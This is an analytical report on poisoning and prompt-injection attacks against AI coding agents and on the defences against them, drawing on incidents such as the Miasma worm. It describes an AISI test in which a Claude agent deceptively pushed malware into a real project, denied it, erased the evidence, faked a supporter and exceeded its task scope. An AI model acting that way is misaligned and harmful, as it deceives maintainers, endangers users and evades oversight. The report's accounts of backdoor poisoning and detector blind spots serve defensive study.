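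Nobody knows how many people lost credentials. The worm uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories, and one account held 236 of them, so it clearly stole from real machines. But one victim may account for several of those repositories. Florescu's five projects had 1,459 stars in total, which SafeDep treats as a rough guide to how many developers had the code on their computers. But the malware ran only if someone downloaded the infected version and then opened it or ran its tests.

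### What the figure of 73 counts

The Hacker News (2026) and Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) report that the worm compromised 73 Microsoft repositories. The number comes from a list of repositories that GitHub disabled on 5 June, all within 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which printed the list, treats the connection to the worm as circumstantial.

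GitHub took 73 repositories offline, but there is direct evidence of infection for far fewer of them. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes one malicious commit to a project called durabletask, and SafeDep's list of infected repositories includes that project and one other. SafeDep could have missed some because GitHub's code search covers only the main branch of each repository, but most of the 73 may still have been clean.

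Microsoft has confirmed only that it removed repositories while investigating "potential malicious content". It announced that some were back online, and later that all were. It also notified what it called a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from the repositories.

The shutdown also caused damage. One of the disabled repositories contains a tool that other companies' automated jobs fetch from GitHub every time they deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, and those jobs failed when the repository became unavailable.

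A month earlier, on 19 May, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of the same Microsoft project's durabletask package to PyPI in 35 minutes. The package normally gets about 417,000 downloads a month, or roughly 580 an hour, and the malicious versions were gone within hours. Kurmi reports that the June commit came through the same contributor's account. As in Florescu's case, the first clean-up had apparently left the attacker a way to regain access.

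### An AI agent as the attacker

In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade a maintainer to accept harmful code, work that normally takes a person's time.

The agent's task was to break into a simulated company network. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found two uninvolved developers through chance matches in names. The agent wrongly concluded that if it planted malicious code in software one of them maintained, an automatic update would carry the code into the simulated network. It acted on this idea for 34 hours.

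The agent looked up the maintainers, then opened a pull request that combined a real bug fix with a hidden program for installing malware. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence. It replaced the malicious code twice after people objected, and used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to vouch for the change. If the maintainer had merged the change, the malicious code would have affected the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

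The maintainer refused. The bystander had opened the code in an isolated environment and seen what it did. AISI's monitoring separately detected the agent on 28 July from traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm.

AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, and most were part of this agent's campaign. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. This isn't a fair comparison of the models, because AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions.

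The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

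In August, AISI's analysis had so far given mixed results, and the institute could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports this uncertainty.

The attack used no new technique. In 2018, the person who took over event-stream also did it by persuading a maintainer. The difference is in the labour, because an agent can write a useful fix, answer objections and invent supporters for 34 hours without supervision, and its operator can run many copies. Suppose, with an invented number, that one maintainer in 100 would accept such a pull request. An agent that approached 300 projects would then have about a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one:

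1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Real campaigns would face obstacles that this calculation leaves out. A model's public version has filters against cyberattacks, running many agents costs money, and maintainers would start to recognise the pattern. AISI nevertheless describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert and there was no reliable technical barrier.

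The agents also tried to influence other AI systems. One planted instructions where it expected automated tools to read and follow them. Another left public messages on GitHub telling agents working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. The messages helped those agents do what they were already trying to do, whereas persuading an agent to work against its user would be harder.

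In another test, Claude published a malicious PyPI package that 15 real systems downloaded. Forkast identifies the model as Mythos 5. This incident had a different cause. Anthropic explains that the test's operators had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake.

### Attempts to poison future training

Unlike these attacks, Poison Fountain, a campaign from January 2026, is intended to change what models learn, but no effect on any model is publicly known.

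Demonstrating that a poisoning campaign had affected a coding model would be difficult. Investigators would have to know which faults the campaign had spread, then show that the model reproduces them more often than a comparable model that was not trained on the material.

Judging by the training experiments, a few hundred documents that all link one rare phrase to one simple behaviour would be a more serious threat than many unrelated mistakes. Developers can also search for material from a campaign with a public name and remove it.

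Miasma may have put material into future training sets by accident. More than a hundred repositories contained the same small startup files, and any dataset that includes old versions or side branches could pick them up even after a maintainer had cleaned the project. But deduplication should remove most of the copies, and the files were designed to run a program on the developer's machine, not to influence a model's training.

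### Undetected attacks, failures and harm

All four incidents were easy to notice. The Amazon Q attacker contacted journalists, and the Cline attacker installed a well-known program on users' machines. Miasma posted stolen credentials in public, and the AISI agent argued with people on an open discussion page. A patient attacker who wanted one company's keys would avoid such visible actions, so the attacks that become public are probably easier to notice than those that don't.

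Organisations can search their own records for less obvious attacks. After the February incident, Cline compared the files in its npm releases with the source code they should have come from and found no other unauthorised version. Anthropic searched its test transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incident as serious as the four it already knew about. Neither search could detect attacks on anyone else, and nobody keeps comparable records of everything that coding agents read on users' machines.

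Incident reports also leave out most failed attacks. When an agent ignores a planted instruction, there is no victim and usually no report. To estimate how often these attacks succeed, we would need to know how many malicious issue titles Cline's helper received and how many it rejected, and, for Miasma, how many people opened an infected project and how many refused to trust it. AISI did publish the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, but those runs took place under conditions that ordinary users don't face.

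The biggest number in a news story often measures something other than harm.

| Incident | Reported number | What it counts | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 950,000 | Installations of all versions | None |
| Cline | 4,000 | Downloads of the tampered version | An unwanted program on an unknown number of machines |
| Miasma at Microsoft | 73 | Repositories that GitHub disabled | At least two infected repositories, and failed deployments at other companies |
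| AISI test | 19 | Unsanctioned actions by agents | None |

The $2,500 theft from a ChatGPT user is unusual because both the model's answer and the victim's loss are public. A stolen credential may cause no visible damage for months, and the company eventually harmed may never learn where the thief got it. Florescu's token was almost five months old when the worm used it.

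## How well the defences work

Florescu took several precautions, but Miasma still reached his repositories through one permission he hadn't revoked. Other defences against poisoning leave similar gaps. Some work at the source or in the training corpus, to keep poison from reaching a tool. Others work during use or inside the model, to limit the effects of any poison that gets through.

### Before the material reaches anyone

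A maintainer can read every proposed change before merging it. This worked against the AI agent in AISI's test, though a bystander helped by running the code and warning about it. Documentation is harder to review because a wrong package name looks much like a right one. A reviewer of Shmueli's poisoned payment guides would have had to look up each package to notice that one didn't exist.

A project can automate that lookup with a regular check that every package and web domain in its documentation exists and belongs to the expected owner. This check would probably have found most of the unregistered names in company guides before Pandex did. It needs to cover ownership because the package in Clerk's documentation existed but belonged to a stranger.

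A review also doesn't cover changes made after it. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR also reports building a malicious skill that spread through a marketplace and gave the company control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR sells its own vetted marketplace, so it benefits if open ones look unsafe.

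Publisher verification and signed releases guard against impersonation, but they do not show that a package's contents are safe. A registry verifies a publisher by confirming who controls an account. A signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a certain key, or from a certain build system, and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

Requiring proof of where a release was built would have helped in only one of two incidents from 2025 and 2026. The thief who published Cline's tampered release needed only a stolen token, which would have been much less useful if releases had to carry proof that they came from Cline's own build system. But Amazon's normal release process built the Amazon Q extension with the destructive prompt already inside, so a signature on it would have been valid.

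Registries also scan packages and remove malicious ones, but people can keep downloading a release until it is removed. Cline's tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. If downloads came at a steady rate, replacing it after one hour would have prevented seven-eighths of them. The malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI during a test was available for about an hour, and the three malicious versions of durabletask for a few hours. Somebody noticed all of these attacks, so they probably make takedowns look faster than they are on average.

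### Cleaning the training corpus

Developers can start by choosing where their data comes from. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that most machine-learning practitioners use datasets from a few elite institutions, which makes it hard for a stranger to pass off a wholly poisoned dataset as a useful one. Choosing trusted sources protects much less against poisoned files in public repositories, because a respected institution may include those files in its own datasets.

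Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists deduplication and automatic filtering among the methods used to clean the model's training data, but doesn't report how much poison they would catch. Deduplication works well against an attacker who posts the same file a thousand times, but it would remove little of the poison in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, who had a model write different documents on thousands of topics.

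How much a filter helps depends on the number of documents the attack needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus holds 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the clean ones:

poisoned documents left = 250 × 0.10 = 25

clean documents removed ≈ 100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000

This filter would probably defeat the attack, because 100 documents were too few in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. Losing 1 per cent of the corpus is affordable too, since developers already throw away far more for quality reasons. The attacker's answer is to publish ten times as many documents:

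poisoned documents needed = 250 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 2,500

A filter that catches nine in ten poisoned documents means an attacker has to write ten times as many. If 250 must get through, the attacker has to write 2,500. The filter is worth using, but a model can write that many documents cheaply.

The developer also wouldn't learn much about the attack from the filter. Only about one in 4,400 of the removed documents would be poisoned, so nobody could find the trigger by reading through them. If the attack needed to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus instead, the developer would be looking for a much larger group of similar documents.

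Group size matters even more for detectors that look for statistical patterns. A spectral signature, for example, measures how far each training example lies along the direction in which the model's internal representations vary most. If poisoned examples make up a share *p* of the data and differ from the clean ones by a distance *d* on average, the difference between the two groups adds this much to the total variance:

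p × (1 − p) × d²

When 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned, the amount is 0.0099 × d². With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, it is about 0.000067 × d², nearly 150 times smaller. Ordinary differences between programs can easily hide a signal that weak, which may be why the method caught none of the 20 in Wang's experiment, although it had done well at 1 per cent in earlier studies.

This detector is also hard to use on large datasets. Wang and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples, so going from 10,000 examples to 300,000 takes 900 times as much. A pretraining corpus has vastly more than 300,000 examples.

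Activation clustering, another detection method, groups examples by which parts of the model they activate. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, it caught less than 1.24 per cent of the poisoned examples when one example in 200 was poisoned.

Three other methods, CodePurify, ONION and OSeql, look for the trigger by hiding pieces of the input and checking how the model's output changes. Wang and colleagues didn't test CodePurify because it is designed for triggers in the code itself and can't find one in a comment. They left out ONION because it deletes suspicious words without checking whether the program still works, and OSeql because it is suited to models that classify inputs rather than models that write text.

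A developer who can't find the poison can try to make a backdoor work less often by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely next fragment. When 0.05 per cent of the training data was poisoned, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the attack's success rate on CodeT5 for two of the three kinds of trigger. When 0.5 per cent or more was poisoned, the success rate stayed over 94 per cent whatever the temperature.

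Even the first result probably overstates how well the defence works, because Wang and colleagues were looking for an exact sentence, which a single random slip was enough to spoil. Changing one encryption setting takes far fewer fragments, so randomness is less likely to prevent it. Programmers also usually want low randomness, because a model that picks unlikely fragments makes more mistakes.

### Approved lists, pinned versions and waiting periods

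Companies can restrict the AI coding tools they use to installing only approved packages or add-ons. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports one such control from November 2026. It lets administrators make Copilot accept skills, extensions and similar additions only when they are bundled in installable plugins.

An approved list is a strong defence against invented package names, because an attacker can register such a name but can't add it to somebody else's list. Lists work less well when a trusted project is compromised. Any company that had approved Cline or Amazon Q would have allowed the tampered versions too.

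Tencent (2026) proposes checking an agent's choice of dependency just before the agent acts on it. Its plugin, Atuin, does this through a hook, a point at which the agent's software must stop and run a check. This is better than telling the model to be careful, because a separate program runs the check and doesn't follow instructions in planted text. The check still depends on accurate information about which packages are dangerous.

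Pinning means fixing an add-on or dependency at one exact version that somebody has reviewed, usually identified by a hash of its contents. A later malicious release has no effect until someone changes the pin. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plug-ins can lack this protection. Without a pinned version or hash, a user who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever the repository contains at that moment, so a single malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Red Hat gives the same warning about automated jobs that load a shared component from a project's main branch. These jobs often have access to passwords or keys.

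Pinning failed to protect users of several coding agents, because the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that they received the same code. AIR disclosed this flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, on 17 September 2026. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that updates fixed the flaw in Claude Code (version 2.1.179) and Codex (version 0.146.0). As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. Only an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit the flaw.

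A simpler defence is to wait until a release has been public for a set time, such as a day or a week, before installing it. This would have stopped most of the short-lived attacks. A one-day wait would have kept out Cline's tampered release, the three versions of durabletask and the package from Claude's test, but not the Amazon Q extension, which stayed available for at least 48 hours.

Waiting to install new releases works only if somebody finds the problem before the wait ends. That doesn't have to depend on early users, because security companies' scanners install many new packages within minutes. Waiting wouldn't have helped much with Miasma's infected repositories, most of which were still infected six days after SafeDep listed them. Waiting also delays security fixes, which arrive as new releases too. A company that waits a week to install every release stays exposed for that week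 to any flaw attackers already know about, so it needs a way to let urgent fixes through.

Generated code needs its own checks, because a model can write a harmful web address into it without installing anything. Chen and colleagues recommend looking up every address in scam lists. This takes little effort and can stop a known scam before the program runs, but newly registered domains will usually pass.

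### Limiting what an agent can damage

Approved lists and pins are meant to keep harmful code out. A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits what the code can do if it runs anyway. The sandbox holds the project but not the user's other files, and the agent can connect only to the few addresses it needs. The agent also gets its own short-lived credentials with few permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent finds fewer secrets and has fewer ways to send them out.

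Isolation has some of the best experimental support of these defences, although the comparison was not designed to test it. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, GLM-4.7 ran harmful code from skills about eleven times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code, which has stricter controls. The two tools differ in other ways, so isolation may not explain the whole difference. Many add-ons run outside any sandbox. According to Red Hat, every component of a Claude Code plug-in has all the permissions of the user who installed it.

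Isolation can also have unintended holes, like the shared cache that linked Cline's temporary machine to its nightly builds. It also doesn't stop the agent from writing insecure code into the project, which the user then moves from the sandbox into the product.

Limiting an agent's network access is difficult because the agent needs that access to do useful work. An agent that adds card payments to an online shop has to download packages and read a manual. GitHub hosts much of what it needs, but Miasma also uploaded stolen credentials there. Blocking all unknown addresses would have kept stolen data from reaching a mock server in many of Zhu's test runs, but it would not have prevented theft through an approved site.

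Many tools ask a person to approve the agent's commands, but people who approve many harmless commands tend to stop reading them. Anthropic has partly moved away from asking for approval by making auto mode the default in Claude Code. This mode has two classifiers that an attack must get past. One (a probe) checks whatever the agent reads for planted instructions, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous.

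In a test with 110 browsing tasks and ten attempts at each, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts had succeeded. The true success rate against auto mode could still be up to about 0.3 per cent, given the number of attempts. A bigger limitation is that the red team had written the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them without anyone adapting them to get past auto mode.

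### Training models to resist planted instructions

Developers also train the model to treat fetched text as information rather than instructions. They give it tasks in which a web page or file contains an order, and reward it for carrying on with what the user asked. The model learns to weigh instructions by their source. This goes further than written warnings, which barely changed the attack success rate in Zhu's experiment.

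On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published new results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones. The indirect score matters more for poisoned documentation, because indirect attacks arrive in outside material. If these scores are the shares of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35.

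Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs an independent benchmark that allows comparisons between developers. The UK and US government AI institutes helped create it. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models, and applied them to 37 scenarios.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
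| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | – | – | 9.2 |

*Probability in per cent that an attacker succeeds at least once. Anthropic's card gives only the last figure for Gemini in its text.*

Most other developers' models had attack success rates between 24 and 53 per cent after fifteen attempts. For coding tasks alone, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's results are very good, but the company chose to publish them, and the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with some of Anthropic's safety classifiers switched on, and the other models as offered through their public services.

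A score like this also goes out of date. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the model's rate after fifteen attempts as 2.0 per cent. The later card gives 4.8 per cent. By then Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test also counted answers from the older models that take over some requests.

### When the attacker can adapt

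A fixed set of attacks tests a model against methods people have already tried. Gray Swan's Shade tool instead learns from its failed attempts. It trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario on newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version that trained for longer on more varied attacks.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
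|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

*Percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the models' reasoning turned on. Probes are classifiers that look for planted instructions.*

Opus 5 looked safe against the earlier attacker, but on the same tasks it failed nine times in ten against the stronger one. The probes helped most models a great deal but hardly helped Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker. Even with the probes, at least one attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

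Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and could try 200 times. That reasoning is fair for an attack on one company's private set-up. It is less reassuring for a poisoned manual, because an attacker can download the same coding agent as everybody else and practise on a similar task before publishing.

When one of Fable 5.1's classifiers flags a request as a possible cyberattack, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64 per cent of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 56.87 per cent of all requests, so Opus 4.8 must have failed almost nine times in ten (56.87 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.89).

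The classifier sorted the requests first and may have passed the less dangerous attacks on to Fable 5.1, so the results don't show that Fable 5.1 alone is nearly immune. In any case, users get the combined system. A safeguard against misuse for hacking had made another danger worse, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 2026 study that tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The files succeeded about 96 per cent of the time on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 per cent on Qwen Code. Qu and colleagues had earlier found that Gemini CLI wrote or ran harmful code for only 14 per cent of their skills. The studies used different skills and may have defined success differently, so the gap doesn't mean that Gemini CLI got worse.

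The high rates fit with how skills work. Users install a skill because they want the agent to follow it, so training a model to ignore instructions in fetched text can't teach it how to treat a file that is supposed to contain instructions.

### A small failure rate across many sessions

Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 per cent for a single attempt sounds negligible. Suppose, with an invented number of readers, that a poisoned manual page reaches two million agent sessions before anyone corrects it:

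2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 sessions in which the agent follows the planted text

GPT-6 Sol's score implies a rate of 2.87 per cent, which would make the number 57,400. These figures show only how many attacks would still succeed at rates that developers present as good. They are not a comparison of the two models, because the two tests used different attacks.

A single company faces the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. If its agents meet 5,000 planted instructions over several years, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of working independently of the others, it is almost certain to suffer at least one success:

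1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Repeated attack attempts are usually not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6 per cent by about the eighth. Instead, attacks succeeded almost immediately on some tasks and failed in all 200 attempts on others.

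A poisoned page will tend to work in most sessions that use the same model on the same task, or in few of them. One page may therefore affect almost nobody and another nearly every reader, although the expected number of victims is still the number of sessions times the average success rate. Attackers can test pages privately first, so an average over many attacks understates the danger from the one they choose to publish.

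VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. A few months later, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario against newer models. Gray Swan's card results don't include Opus 4.6, but a perfect score evidently depends as much on the attacker as on the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

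### Recovering from poison

Registry staff can withdraw a malicious package within hours, and after that nobody new can install it. Users who already have it must delete it, look for what it changed and replace every credential it could have read. The last step is easy to get wrong. Cline, for example, deleted the wrong token. Users who run agents must also check the agents' instruction files, because any planted text that an agent copied into them will keep misleading other agents after the package is gone.

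A poisoned model takes longer to repair. Retraining without the poisoned documents is the most thorough option, but it is expensive and fails if the developer has missed enough of them. Until a new version is ready, the developer can quickly send users back to an older model, though Anthropic's results show that an older model may be much easier to attack in other ways. If the model's weights have been published, people will keep using copies that the developer can't recall.

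Patching can work well if the developer knows what the backdoor does and can train the model on the opposite behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did. Ordinary further training had little effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest agent. So most of the work is finding the trigger, and a filter that discards poison without identifying it doesn't help developers do that.

Filtering the output is the fastest repair. If a backdoor always names the same package, the registry can remove the package. If it makes agents download a script from a certain server, as in Hu's experiment, blocking that server stops the attack for every copy of the model at once, even though the agents keep trying to download the script. Both repairs work because the attacker had to choose a name when writing the training documents. A backdoor that produces insecure code has no fixed name to block,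 so the developer would need a scanner that recognises the flaw. General-purpose guardrails caught few of the malicious programs in the audit by Chen and colleagues.

### Who should have to fix it

When a poisoned page misleads an agent, at least four groups could have prevented it, and each can reasonably argue that the others should have.

Model developers can point out that nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to these attacks, so whoever gives one access to passwords and a command line should limit what it can do. This argument is strong for planted instructions but weak for poisoned training data, because only the developer can inspect that data, and most developers tell outsiders little about it.

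Tool makers can argue that users choose which projects to trust and which commands to allow, and that an agent that refuses too much is useless. GitHub took a similar position in February 2026, when PromptArmor reported that Copilot's command-line agent could download and run malware. GitHub confirmed the finding and closed the report a day later, calling it a known issue that posed no significant security risk. AIR, by contrast, argues that a marketplace cannot fully protect users from Plugin4Shell because the failure happens inside the agent.

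Package registries are useful because anyone can publish to them, which is the best argument against stricter checks. Requiring staff to approve every package would slow down thousands of harmless authors, and scanners that wrongly flag honest work would drive some of them away. Still, a registry can protect all its users by removing one malicious package, and it can see suspicious patterns across accounts that no single user could notice.

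Volunteer maintainers perhaps have the strongest case for being spared more security work. They give their work away, usually without any warranty, and companies that earn money from it could pay for reviews. Florescu lost access to his own account during the incident and couldn't clean his repositories. But a maintainer also decides who may publish under a name that thousands of projects trust, as the handover of event-stream showed, and nobody else knows the project as well.

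It is better to assign each defence to whoever can provide it with the least total effort than to whoever is to blame for the flaw. Constantin describes the repair for Plugin4Shell as a single line of code, and four companies could make it for all their users, so it makes little sense to expect each plugin author or customer to work around the flaw. For the same reason, model developers should check training data, and registries should block package names that models commonly invent. Volunteers should be asked to do the least, since a few more hours of review from each of them adds up to a great deal of work, and the defence fails wherever one of them is too busy. Context7's operator fixed its "custom rules" flaw in five days for every tool that used the service, and users of those tools didn't have to do anything.
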